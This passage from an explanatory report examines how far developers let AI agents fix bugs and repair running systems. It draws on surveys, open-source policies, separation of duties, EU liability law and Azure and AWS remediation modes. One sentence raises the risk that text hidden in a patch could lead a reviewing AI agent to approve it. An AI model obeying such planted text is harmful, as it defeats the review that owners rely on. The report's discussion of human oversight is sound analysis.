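### What Microsoft's developers would allow

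The researchers emailed a survey to 8,000 developers and received 1,193 responses. They discarded responses that were incomplete, careless, or had too little written detail to classify, which left 448. Each person chose two or three areas of their work and answered two open questions about each: where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Together, the answers showed the developer's ceiling, the highest level of autonomy they would accept for a task. For example, someone who wrote that AI should repair failing tests but never merge a change on its own would have a ceiling of L3.

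Three language models sorted the resulting 1,535 answers into the five levels by majority vote. As a check, two researchers independently classified the answers of 67 participants. Their classifications closely matched the models' (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

The median ceiling was L3, where AI does the work and a developer approves it. Of the answers, 74% were at or below L3, 10% were at L4 and 16% were at L5. About 8% of the answers fell between two levels, and the researchers counted these at the lower one. Even if all of these belonged above L3, about two-thirds of the answers would still be at or below it.

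More answers reached L5 than L4, which is surprising because L4 lets developers stop approving fixes but still veto them. Perhaps few people think to write that AI may go ahead unless they object.

The survey groups bug fixing with coding, refactoring, performance work and building AI into products under "development". The median for that group was L3, but the researchers give no separate figure for bug fixing. Developers accepted less autonomy in design and planning, and in mentoring and communication, where the median was L2. A single repair can involve more than one of these areas. Changing the wholesaler's "more than 100" to "100 or more" is development, but deciding whether customers may order fractions of a kilogram is closer to design, where most developers wanted only suggestions.

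Developers had 1.67 times the odds of accepting more autonomy in testing, code review and security as in development, after adjusting for who answered. The raw difference is less clear, because 26% of answers about this work went beyond L3, the same share as for all work together. Developers were happy to hand over security scans and test writing, but they wanted to keep the authority to approve code. One would let a good enough AI take over code review, but only with "mandatory human post-review". Software that approves pull requests, as Copilot now can, takes over one of the judgments these developers most wanted to keep.

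### Accountability, identity and workload

Developers also rated how valuable and demanding each task was, how accountable they felt for it, and how much they identified with it (enjoyed it and saw it as part of who they were). Choudhuri and colleagues estimated how these ratings, and some of the developers' traits, related to willingness to let AI cross each boundary. Each odds ratio in this table is for an increase of one standard deviation, and a ratio below 1 means that developers who scored higher were less willing to let AI cross. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and bold marks statistically significant results.

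| Higher score on | Letting AI produce the work (L2 to L3) | Letting AI decide (L3 to L4) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability for the task | **0.82** (0.70–0.98) | 0.91 (0.76–1.09) |
| Identification with the task | 0.89 (0.74–1.07) | **0.78** (0.64–0.95) |
| Demands of the task | 0.97 (0.83–1.14) | **1.20** (1.05–1.42) |
| Value of the task | 0.95 (0.79–1.13) | 1.05 (0.87–1.27) |
| Experience with AI | 1.27 (1.00–1.61) | **1.29** (1.01–1.65) |
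| Tolerance of risk | 1.40 (1.00–1.96) | **1.46** (1.03–2.07) |

These effects are modest. In the survey, 26% of answers were above L3, meaning that the developer would let AI decide. If that share holds for a typical task, then by a rough calculation an odds ratio of 0.78 lowers it to about 22%, 1.20 raises it to about 30%, and 1.46 raises it to about 34%.

In the written answers, one developer accepted feedback from AI but did not want it to "handle" any of the work, because the developer was accountable for it. Another pointed out that approving code "puts my name on it". A developer who enjoyed solving programming problems didn't want to hand AI a design and get all the code back. Another developer loved coding but had too much work to keep doing it alone.

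Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that accountability matters at the action boundary and identity at the decision-making boundary. One might have expected the reverse, because people who love the craft might want to write the code themselves and people who answer for it might want to sign it off. The table supports the distinction only weakly, because both ratings pointed toward less autonomy at both boundaries, and the ranges for each rating overlap so much that its effect could be the same at both. When the researchers analyzed all five levels together, identity was the only one of the four task ratings with a clear effect.

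The factors in that combined analysis, including the type of task, together explained only about 7% of the variation in the answers. Adding consistent differences between individual developers raised this to 49%. Developers therefore differ a lot in ways that these ratings hardly capture. A manager who wants to know what a team will accept would do better to ask its members than to guess from their jobs.

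The sample also has limits, since all the developers worked for one company that strongly promotes AI. The researchers argue that this culture would, if anything, make people less likely to refuse AI autonomy, so reluctance may be greater elsewhere. Only 15% of the people invited responded. The researchers also dropped 412 respondents, nearly as many as they kept, because their written answers had too little detail. People with strong views about AI, for or against, were probably more willing to write substantial answers. The survey also measured wishes rather than habits, and many developers who want the right to approve also bypass permission prompts or accept them unread.

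### Few interruptions and the last word

Researchers built repair tools for years before asking many developers which decisions they wanted to keep. In *Let's Talk With Developers, Not About Developers*, Winter, Nowack and colleagues reviewed 260 repair studies and found that only 17 included any study of people. Later surveys covered tools much weaker than today's agents, but the preferences they found seem similar to those developers have now.

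In 2021, Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues surveyed 103 software practitioners for *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair*. Most (72%) were willing to review a tool's patches. The same share would look at up to five patches before losing trust or interest, but only 22% would look at as many as ten. Most also wanted little interaction with the tool. Of the 103, 71 would give it some input, such as a failing test, and expect no further questions, while three imagined a lot of interaction.

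Noller and colleagues conclude that developers will fully trust a patch only after reviewing it by hand, but their evidence for this is fairly weak. When asked what else would increase their trust, 10 people mentioned manual inspection, while 17 mentioned thorough checks with tests and static analysis.

Developers can want few interruptions and still want to make the final decision on a patch. A question halfway through a repair interrupts their work, while a finished patch can wait until they have time to think about it. A tool that asks for permission twenty times and then merges the patch automatically does the opposite of what most of these developers want.

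*Towards Developer-Centered Automatic Program Repair* (Winter, Nowack and colleagues, 2022) reports on focus groups with 17 people at Bloomberg, which was trying out a repair tool called Fixie. One participant wanted about one message a week. Another was happy with any patch that took no more than five minutes to read. A third had ignored fixes from Fixie that made no obvious sense, because there was no colleague to ask about them.

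Timing seemed to matter a great deal. Bloomberg's developers generally accepted about 10% of Fixie's pull requests, but they accepted 61 of 127 (48%) at a one-day event where teams competed to work through them. The fixes at the event were part of a planned migration, so developers may have wanted them more. Still, a low acceptance rate can result from patches arriving when nobody has time for them, as well as from bad patches.

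Fixie's users disagreed about whether it should ever merge a fix automatically. One would not allow it "in any case". Others would accept it for very minor changes, in code with good test coverage, or when a fix had sat unmerged for a long time. A security expert first wanted six to eight months in which developers approved 99% of fixes without hesitation. But people who have stopped reading the fixes also approve without hesitation, so a count of approved fixes that later turned out to be wrong would be more informative.

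The researchers advised companies to build trust with small, simple fixes before attempting harder ones, and to keep developers approving fixes for the time being. They also wanted tools to suit each developer's appetite for risk. Similarly, Ghorbani, Cassee and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste*, recommended more settings for GitHub bots so that people and projects can choose for themselves.

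In interviews and a survey about imagined situations, Ghorbani and colleagues found that developers generally preferred bots with little autonomy, though more experienced developers preferred more autonomy. At Microsoft, years of building software made no clear difference to developers' preferences, but experience with AI did. Familiarity with the tools may matter more than seniority, but people who like handing work to AI may also gain more experience with it.

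In *How do developers really feel about bug fixing?*, Winter, Bowes and colleagues surveyed 386 developers and asked them to rank three kinds of repair tool.

| The tool | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers several fixes to choose from | 88.0% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Offers fixes to approve | 7.3% | 62.4% | 30.3% |
| Applies fixes automatically | 4.7% | 32.1% | 63.2% |

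The 88% figure shows strong support for staying involved. But the 30.3% in the last column who ranked approval third must have ranked automatic repair above it. Some may not have thought hard about the order of the two options they liked less. Still, the result suggests that a sizable minority would rather choose between fixes, or leave the repair entirely to the tool, than only accept or reject what it produces, the option current products mostly offer.

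### Trusting what is easy to check

The latest large survey also shows that developers value checking AI output. In October 2026, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* reported how far 14,304 people trusted the output of AI tools at work. Nearly half (48.0%) trusted it when they could easily verify it. Another 16.3% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks. A further 12.3% did not trust it for most work tasks. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions, the answer closest to letting AI decide alone.

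Trust in AI probably grew much less than these results suggest. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, presents them as a huge rise, from 31% of respondents in 2025 to 87%, but the answer options changed. In 2025, people rated their trust in AI's accuracy. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reported that about a third expressed some trust, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that 46% distrusted it, up from 31% in 2024. The new 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk work, many of whom would probably have counted as distrustful a year earlier. Over the same period, the share with a favorable view of AI tools rose only from 60% to 62%. Our World in Data also warns that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

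People use AI in ways that fit their conditional trust in it. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% for deploying, operating or troubleshooting systems in production. A developer can usually rerun a failed test on a laptop in seconds, whereas a mistake in production affects users immediately.

Ease of checking is a sensible condition, but a plausible but wrong patch, such as the wholesaler's "more than 99", can look as easy to verify as a correct one.

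### What better tools would and wouldn't change

Many developers want control because they expect bad patches. In the survey of 386 developers, 89% at least somewhat agreed that they would worry about the accuracy of automatic patches. Better agents should reduce that worry, and probably already have, since some respondents doubted that software could repair a complex system at all. Better explanations should also help people who reject a fix because they don't understand it.

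Among developers who wanted to choose between fixes, about 47% cited the need for human judgment, 25% the importance of having a choice, and only 23% distrust. One developer argued that a bug can have several solutions, depending on how the program should behave, so a tool that offers just one is less useful. A more capable model can list the options, but someone still has to choose if nobody has written down which behavior is right. This justifies asking a person about an ambiguous bug, but it's a poor reason to require approval for fixing a crash that has only one sensible repair.

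Developers' enjoyment of bug fixing doesn't depend on how good the repair tool is. Winter and colleagues found that developers considered bug fixing both more satisfying and more frustrating than their work in general, although researchers often assume that developers would be glad to be rid of it. A third called it always satisfying, and 10% called it always frustrating.

What developers like and dislike about fixing bugs suggests what automation would take away. About 29% most liked improving the product, and they could still enjoy that if an agent wrote the fix. The 15% who named the challenge and the 13% who named learning would lose more. The most common complaints were the time it takes (32%) and having to find the bug (31%). A tool that located the fault and left the repair to the developer would remove much of what they dislike. A repair agent also writes the fix and leaves developers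 to read it, which hardly anyone in these surveys named as something they enjoy.

An employer may reasonably decide that getting fixes to customers sooner matters more than whether developers enjoy writing them. But if the work becomes dull enough, good developers may leave, taking their knowledge of the code with them. Winter and colleagues list motivation and retention among the things that repair tools could affect. Choudhuri and colleagues advise against building a professional identity around tasks that AI can't do yet, because each new model leaves fewer of them. They would rather developers took pride in their judgment and companies included it in job descriptions and promotion criteria.

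A developer who is responsible for the code has a reason to want a say in it, even if a more accurate agent makes failure less likely. If the rules about who is responsible for a fix changed, developers' desire to approve fixes might change too.

How people think about a decision may also depend on when they learn they must justify it. Choudhuri and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify a decision, but tend to defend what they did when they have to justify it only after they know the outcome. At L4, a developer may not look at a patch until something has gone wrong. The researchers suggest holding people accountable for how they reviewed a change as well as for how it turned out. That seems fairer than blaming a reviewer for every bug, though it would be hard to enforce without records of what the reviewer did.

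### Losing the skill to judge a fix

Another reason to keep some of the work is that people may forget how to do it. The classic statement of this problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, about industrial plants and similar systems. When a machine runs a process, the operator's job becomes watching it and taking over if it fails. But operators who only watch get little practice, and the machine tends to fail in unusual conditions, when taking over requires more skill than normal. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

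Most people who now review agents' patches learned to debug without agents. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that if companies automate entry-level work, junior developers will never build the judgment that senior ones need. They also describe developers who keep their title and their veto but can no longer follow what they are approving. These are predictions based on survey answers and theories about work, and the survey didn't measure anyone's skill.

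In early 2026, Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment on how using AI affects learning, reported in *How AI impacts skill formation*. According to a review of such research, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), they had professional software engineers learn a new programming library, a package of ready-made code. Those who could use AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and did not finish the task significantly faster. Screen recordings suggested that people who engaged with the AI's answers learned about as much as usual, while those who delegated the work to it learned less.

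Other experiments in the review suggest that how people use AI matters at least as much as whether they use it. In trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved performance while people had it but worsened their later performance without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In an experiment with 211 people, access to an assistant instead raised later unaided scores overall, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained had mostly asked for explanations.

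Participants in these experiments chose how to use the AI. Those who delegated may have been less interested or less able to begin with, so telling everyone to ask for explanations might not help as much as the comparison suggests. Shen and Tamkin also studied people learning something new, while Bainbridge was mainly concerned with experts losing skills they already have. A short experiment can't show whether a developer with ten years of debugging experience loses that skill after two years of approving patches.

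If automation does erode developers' skills, requiring human approval does little to prevent it. At L3 the agent already finds the cause and writes the fix, so the developer who approves it practices reading patches but not writing them. Approval would also become less useful over time, because the reviewer would understand less. Loss of skill is therefore a better argument for having people repair some bugs themselves than for having them approve every patch. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend reserving a share of entry-level work as practice. For instance, a team could ask a junior developer to find the cause of a bug before opening the agent's patch.

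Programmers have given up skills before without much harm. Few can now write machine code, because compilers produce it reliably. Losing the ability to repair code would do as little harm only if agents became so reliable that nobody had to check their work or take over from them. Until then, the bugs that agents fail to fix will probably be the hardest ones, and the people who have to fix them will need more skill than their predecessors did.

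### Developers who want full automation

A quarter of the answers in the Microsoft survey accepted AI acting without required approval. One developer thought that AI should take over development in general, and that a clearly worded request "shouldn't require too much oversight". Another wanted product managers to describe what needed testing and let AI handle the rest. In Winter and colleagues' older survey, about half of those who were very positive about repair tools expected an easier job or a lighter workload. Some looked forward to spending the time saved on new features, and one called the idea "heaven sent".

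In that survey, 4.7% of developers ranked automatic repair first, compared with the 16% of answers at Microsoft that reached L5. The difference isn't good evidence of a trend, because the older survey asked only about bug fixing and offered approval as an alternative, while the Microsoft figure covers everything from security scans to documentation. The L5 label may also overstate how much automation developers wanted, since the one who didn't want "too much" oversight presumably still wanted some.

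The workload argument is stronger than it is usually taken to be, because if nobody has time to read an agent's patches, requiring approval produces only delays or careless approvals. A team in that position might be safer if it admitted that nobody was reviewing the simplest fixes and put the effort into better tests and quick ways to undo bad patches. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that a team under pressure could hand over difficult work along with tedious work, because both count the same when work is measured by volume.

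The people most willing to give up approval also had more experience with AI and a higher tolerance of risk. That experience is a reason to listen to them, since they may know better than skeptics what the tools can do. Their tolerance of risk counts for less, because the mistakes a review would have caught, such as a wrong price or a data leak, usually harm someone other than the developer who skipped it.

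## Who answers for a fix that an agent wrote

Suppose the wholesaler's ordering system keeps creating duplicate customer accounts, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug and remove the extras. The agent's patch treats any two accounts with the same company name as duplicates. No test includes two customers who share a name, so the tests pass. A colleague who has reviewed thirty patches that day glances at the test results and approves this one just before going home. Overnight the new code deletes the addresses and order histories of 400 real customers, and the latest backup is a week old.

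Everyone will want to know who is accountable, but the word can mean at least four things.

| Meaning of "accountable" | Who that is here | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as the author | The agent, the developer or both | How the tool labels its changes, and the project's rules |
| Approved the change | The tired colleague | The review record |
| Has to repair the damage | Whoever is on call that night | The team's schedule |
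| Legally liable | Usually the wholesaler | Law and contracts |

The engineer on call never saw the patch but may spend the weekend rebuilding accounts. The colleague approved it, but the customers' contracts are with the wholesaler, and employers generally have to pay for mistakes that employees make at work. The wholesaler could try to recover the money from the company that sells the agent, though software vendors' contracts usually exclude or cap such claims. When Microsoft's developers told Choudhuri and colleagues how accountable they felt for a task, they could have meant any of these kinds of accountability.

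### What open-source projects expect of the submitter

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document puts most of the responsibility for a patch on the person who submits it. That person must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's license, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An assistant that finds a bug should try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and state what it couldn't test. It must never send anything itself. It may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that kernel patches carry, because only a human can legally make the declaration it represents.

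That declaration covers less than the word "sign-off" suggests. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, requires the same line, and QEMU's *Code provenance* explains that it certifies the contributor's legal right to contribute the code. A patch with an honest sign-off can still delete 400 accounts. Kernel developers record a technical review with a separate line, "Reviewed-by", which also does not guarantee that the patch works.

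The kernel's rules for AI-assisted patches go further than the ordinary sign-off by requiring the submitter to review the code. But "full responsibility" doesn't mean paying for the damage, because the kernel's license disclaims liability as far as the law allows. If a faulty kernel patch destroyed the wholesaler's records, the submitter would have to answer the maintainers' questions, would probably help correct the code, and might have more trouble getting the next patch accepted.

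The kernel has had less success in recording which patches involved AI. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Linux 7.0 came with a rule that such patches should carry an "Assisted-by" line. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh test release, had one. Actual AI use is probably much wider, since many contributors didn't know about the rule and others left the line out on purpose. In October 2026 the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping the rule, and by early November the kernel's rules for AI assistants no longer mentioned it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in the same discussion that developers' understanding of their code is what counts, whatever tools they use.

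Making submitters responsible for their patches works better than requiring them to label an agent's work, because they are just as responsible if they hide the agent's part.

Individual maintainers may require extra testing or reject a patch outright, according to the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*. Greg Kroah-Hartman rejects model-written patches in the kernel's "staging" area, where drivers wait until they are good enough for the main kernel. Linux Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* describes his one exception, a valid fix that the submitter has tested on the actual hardware. The exception therefore requires evidence as well as a responsible person. He estimates that at least a third of the security problems models report there are "flat out wrong or harmful". In the wholesaler's case, testing the patch on a copy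 of the real customer list would probably have exposed the mistake, however tired the reviewer was.

LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, is stricter. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to look at it. LLVM always treats the contributor, not the agent, as the author. It bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, such as GitHub's @claude agent. It also forbids using AI on issues labeled "good first issue", which it keeps as practice for newcomers.

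LLVM's main concern is its maintainers' time. Under its "golden rule", a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time maintainers spend reviewing it. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, describes a related problem in the Rust language's main repository, where polished work no longer shows that the contributor made an effort or understood it. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes a QEMU bug report of nearly 4,000 words. It was persuasive, but he still couldn't tell whether the bug was critical, and he notes that people get tired after hours of reading such text.

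It makes sense to require the submitter to do the first careful reading, because they chose to send the patch and have only one to read, while a maintainer may have dozens they didn't ask for. At the wholesaler, the developer who gave the agent its task knew what "duplicate" was supposed to mean, and would have been much more likely than the tired colleague to notice that the patch compared only names.

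LLVM has made one exception, for a bot that repairs the files used by Bazel, a tool for building software. A person still reviews and merges every fix, and the reviewers are the people who used to make these repairs by hand, according to a participant in the thread *[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot*. LLVM's council approved the bot partly because those reviewers accept responsibility for its pull requests, and said in its decision that the approval sets no precedent. Because no person submits the patch, the reviewer takes on the submitter's responsibility. That seems fair here, because the reviewers know the files and the bot saves them work.

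QEMU used to refuse all AI-generated code. In December 2026 it began to accept limited, labeled contributions, though not yet large changes, as OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026) reports. Developers take responsibility for the AI-generated code they submit, and only people may open pull requests or write to maintainers. Torvalds is much friendlier to AI than QEMU has been, but his project and QEMU now have nearly the same rules on these two points.

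### Separating the author from the approver

Companies that handle money usually want one person to make a change and another to approve it. Accountants call this separation of duties. It catches honest mistakes, and it means that an employee who wants to divert payments to a private account needs an accomplice.

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. A developer could have avoided this rule by giving a task to an agent and then approving the result as if a colleague had written it. GitHub prevented this when it launched Copilot's coding agent in 2025. In a project that requires approvals, someone other than the developer who requested the work has to give one. Other agents may lack this protection if they have their own accounts, because GitHub may be unable to tell who assigned the task. If an agent works through the developer's account, the pull request is in the developer's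 name and the ordinary rule applies.

Version 4.0.1 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which applies to businesses that handle card data, requires a company to review its custom software for vulnerabilities before release. If the review is manual, the reviewer must know about secure coding and cannot be the author. Management must also approve the change before release, and the approver cannot be the author or the reviewer, so a manual review involves three people.

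The rule about a separate reviewer covers only manual reviews, and the standard also allows automated code review. Even when the review is automated, an authorized party has to approve each change to a live system, and the company has to document that approval, test the change, and have a way to return to a secure state if it fails. The standard doesn't require this party to read the code. It also doesn't specify whether an AI could be the authorized party, so a company that tried this would have to persuade the assessor who checks its compliance.

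The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the main American law on financial controls, requires the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, but it has no rule about who approves a software patch. Companies and their auditors have developed their own controls, which commonly stop developers from deploying their own changes to systems that feed data into the accounts. A company could in principle redesign those controls around an AI reviewer, but it would have to convince its auditors that the controls still worked.

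Whether a second AI is independent enough depends partly on which mistakes it shares with the first. As a made-up example, suppose a reviewing model catches 80% of wrong patches in general but only 40% of those written by another copy of itself, because both misread instructions in the same way. Of 100 wrong patches by its copy, it would let through 60 instead of 20. A model that takes "same name" to mean "same customer" when it writes a patch may well make the same mistake when it reviews the patch. A model from another company would probably share fewer mistakes, and a check against real data would share fewer still.

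For fraud, the important point is who controls the reviewing agent. If one developer can write the instructions for both agents, that person effectively writes and approves the fix. Cursor's Team plan allows something close to this, since every member can edit the approval agent's settings. If a security team controls the reviewing agent and developers can't change it, the two roles are separate, and this may be harder to get around than a requirement that two friendly colleagues agree. Someone would still have to make sure that text hidden in a patch couldn't cause the reviewing agent to approve it.

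The Linux kernel uses AI review to supplement human judgment. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes how kernel developers run several models on each patch to weed out false findings. LLVM forbids review tools that publish comments before a person has checked them. In both projects, a person remains responsible for the patch.

### What EU product law requires

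Two new EU laws make companies responsible for the software they sell, and neither requires a person to review each patch.

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a list of the components inside them, and fix vulnerabilities "without delay" during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. They must also carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security. A company could meet that requirement partly through human code review, but the Act doesn't specify who or what must review each change.

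The Act's reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Most of the other duties apply from December 11, 2027. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

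If anything, the Act discourages slow approval. A security patch that waits three weeks for review because nobody has time to read it is hard to reconcile with "without delay". But a manufacturer that rushed out a bad automatic fix could create a new vulnerability and break the Act in another way.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products, explicitly including software. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Whether a conscientious engineer approved a patch therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the manufacturer is liable. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that come from later updates under its control.

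The two laws are connected. If a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered, a court must presume that it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The Cyber Resilience Act can supply such rules, so records of tests and reviews could be valuable evidence in court about the product itself.

Neither law would do much for the wholesaler's customers. The wholesaler runs the ordering system but doesn't sell it, so it isn't a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Product Liability Directive compensates only natural persons, and it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. Shops that lost their order histories would have to rely on their contracts with the wholesaler. The wholesaler might also have duties under EU data-protection law if the lost records included personal data, such as shopkeepers' names and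 phone numbers.

The result would be different if a similar mistake in a home backup program deleted a family's photographs. The family could claim compensation from the program's maker, whether or not a person had approved the patch. If they could restore the photographs from another copy at no cost, they might have no loss to claim for. Volunteers who develop free software outside any commercial activity are exempt from this liability, but a company that builds their code into a product it sells can still be liable.

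### When the approver has little control

One argument for human approval is that nobody can hold a computer accountable, so a computer must never make a management decision. It comes from a slide that programmers often share, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course. The premise about accountability still seems right, because an agent has no money to pay compensation and no career to lose, and retraining a model repairs it rather than punishing it.

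Somebody has to answer for what an agent does, but this doesn't mean that a person must approve each patch. The company that chose to run the agent can answer for it, just as a bakery is responsible for a piece of glass in a loaf even if nobody inspected that loaf. The Product Liability Directive treats software makers in a similar way. Accountability requires only that the agent have an owner who can pay and who can switch it off.

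A better argument is that a reviewer who expects to answer for a patch has an incentive to read it properly. But this helps only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to do so. Reviewing thirty patches in an eight-hour day leaves at most 16 minutes for each, even without breaks or other work. The students in Yabesi and colleagues' experiment spent about seven minutes on each small patch and still misjudged a third of them.

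*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that a person can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the plant signaled a valve to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators even though the panel had misled them.

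Another of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with contradictory readings. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that explanations centered on those mistakes leave out how automation had reduced the pilots' practice and then returned control to them in especially difficult conditions.

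The wholesaler's reviewer could easily end up in the same position. The approval records the reviewer's name and the time, so an investigator will find it within minutes. It takes longer to establish that a manager had tripled the number of agents without adding reviewers, or that nobody had tested the backups, so an organization that wants a quick answer can blame the reviewer and look no further.

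But not every approver is a scapegoat. A pilot in a stalling aircraft has seconds to act, while a reviewer can leave a patch until the morning, and rejecting this one would have saved the accounts. Some people have real control and neglect it. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. American accident investigators faulted the driver's inattention and also criticized Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive.

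Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) offers a way to keep people responsible without putting all the responsibility on the last person to act. It sets two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who designs or operates it and understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. That person need not approve each action. At the wholesaler, it could be the engineering manager who decided which tasks the agent may take on, how many patches each reviewer gets, and whether code that deletes customer data needs a trial run first.

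On this view the reviewer still bears some of the blame for approving a deletion without reading it. The manager bears more if thirty patches a day was a normal workload, and less if the reviewer was free to say "I can't look at this today" and didn't. That freedom is an important difference between the wholesaler and the open-source projects. A kernel contributor who takes full responsibility for a patch can decide not to send it, and LLVM's Bazel reviewers agreed to answer for the bot, but an employee with a queue to clear by six o'clock may never have agreed to answer for the patches in it.

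## Automatic repair of running systems

Remediation means restoring a running system, for example by restarting it, returning it to an earlier version or patching it urgently. A patch in a review queue can usually wait until morning, but a wholesaler whose ordering system stops taking orders at 3 a.m. loses sales every hour until it is restored. An agent that repairs a running system directly affects real customers and their data, and some of its mistakes can't be undone.

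Waiting for approval can take longer than the rest of the repair. Suppose an agent takes four minutes to find the cause of an outage and one minute to restart the service, but the engineer on call needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and read the proposal. Approval stretches a five-minute outage to 20 minutes. The delay is worthwhile if the engineer stops the agent from deleting the customer database, but not if the agent only proposed restarting a frozen program.

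### From alert to rollback

Repair usually starts with an alert, which monitoring software raises when a measurement, such as the share of requests that fail, crosses a limit. An AI agent then compares logs, measurements and recent changes to find the cause. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, a rise in server errors sets off an alarm. Within four minutes, the company's agent traces the errors to a database that is refusing some writes because of recently deployed code. It recommends either adding database capacity or going back to the previous code.

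After the action, the agent checks whether the errors have stopped. It may need to keep checking for hours, because restarting a program that slowly runs out of memory can make every measurement look normal for that long. If the action made things worse, the agent rolls it back and tries something else.

A wrong diagnosis therefore does more harm when the resulting action is harder to undo. This table ranks the usual actions from easiest to hardest to undo.

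| Action | How to undo it | What may be lost anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Nothing to undo | Orders in progress; evidence of the cause in the program's memory |
| Added capacity | Remove it | The money it cost |
| Return to an earlier version | Deploy the newer version again | The newer version's fixes, in the meantime |
| Configuration change | Put the old setting back | Whatever the new setting caused, such as early deletion of records |
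| Code patch | Remove the patch and deploy again | Customers' trust, after wrong prices or mistaken emails |
| Data change | Restore a backup, if there is one | Everything customers entered since the backup |

The order is only a rule of thumb, because a one-line configuration change that opens the customer database to the internet is far worse than most bad code patches.

Software restarted programs and added servers automatically long before language models could help. Many embedded devices have a watchdog timer, which restarts the device if its program stops sending a regular signal. Amazon began offering automatic scaling of rented servers in 2009, and deployment tools have long been able to restore the previous version when a new one fails its health checks. Simple rules work well here because the response is the same whatever the cause, and a mistaken restart does little harm. But these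 rules don't fix the cause, so a watchdog may keep restarting the same faulty program.

A language model can look for the cause of a problem and choose a response that fits. Microsoft says its agent for the Azure cloud may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and added capacity in another. A model can also write new configuration, patches and database commands for problems nobody anticipated. Language models therefore extend automation mainly to the repairs in the lower half of the table, where mistakes are hardest to reverse.

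### How Microsoft and Amazon divide the decision

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent helps keep online services running. In Review mode, which is L3, it investigates, proposes an action such as restarting a slow service, and waits for an administrator to click "Approve" or "Deny". In Autonomous mode, it restarts the service and reports afterwards. This is closer to L5 than to L4, because the restart is over before anyone could veto it.

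A team chooses a mode for each incident response plan and each scheduled task. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test systems and daily health checks. Yet the same page lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans. Another copy of the page lists Review, so a team would be wise to check the setting itself.

In Review mode, the agent asks for approval only before it changes Azure infrastructure. It can send emails and post messages without asking, unless the team adds its own controls. It may therefore need approval for a restart, which is easy to recover from, but not for an irreversible action such as emailing customers incorrect information.

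Microsoft advises teams to start in Review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous for the kinds of action they consistently approve. Consistent approval is as weak a test here as it was for Bloomberg's patches. A better test is how often an approved action fixed the problem permanently, which monitoring software can record.

AWS has been more cautious. Its Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent, could not change customers' systems until August 25, 2026, and AWS's *What's new* explains that such changes are off by default. Once a customer turns them on, the agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps to reverse it, and AWS says a person must approve the operation before it runs.

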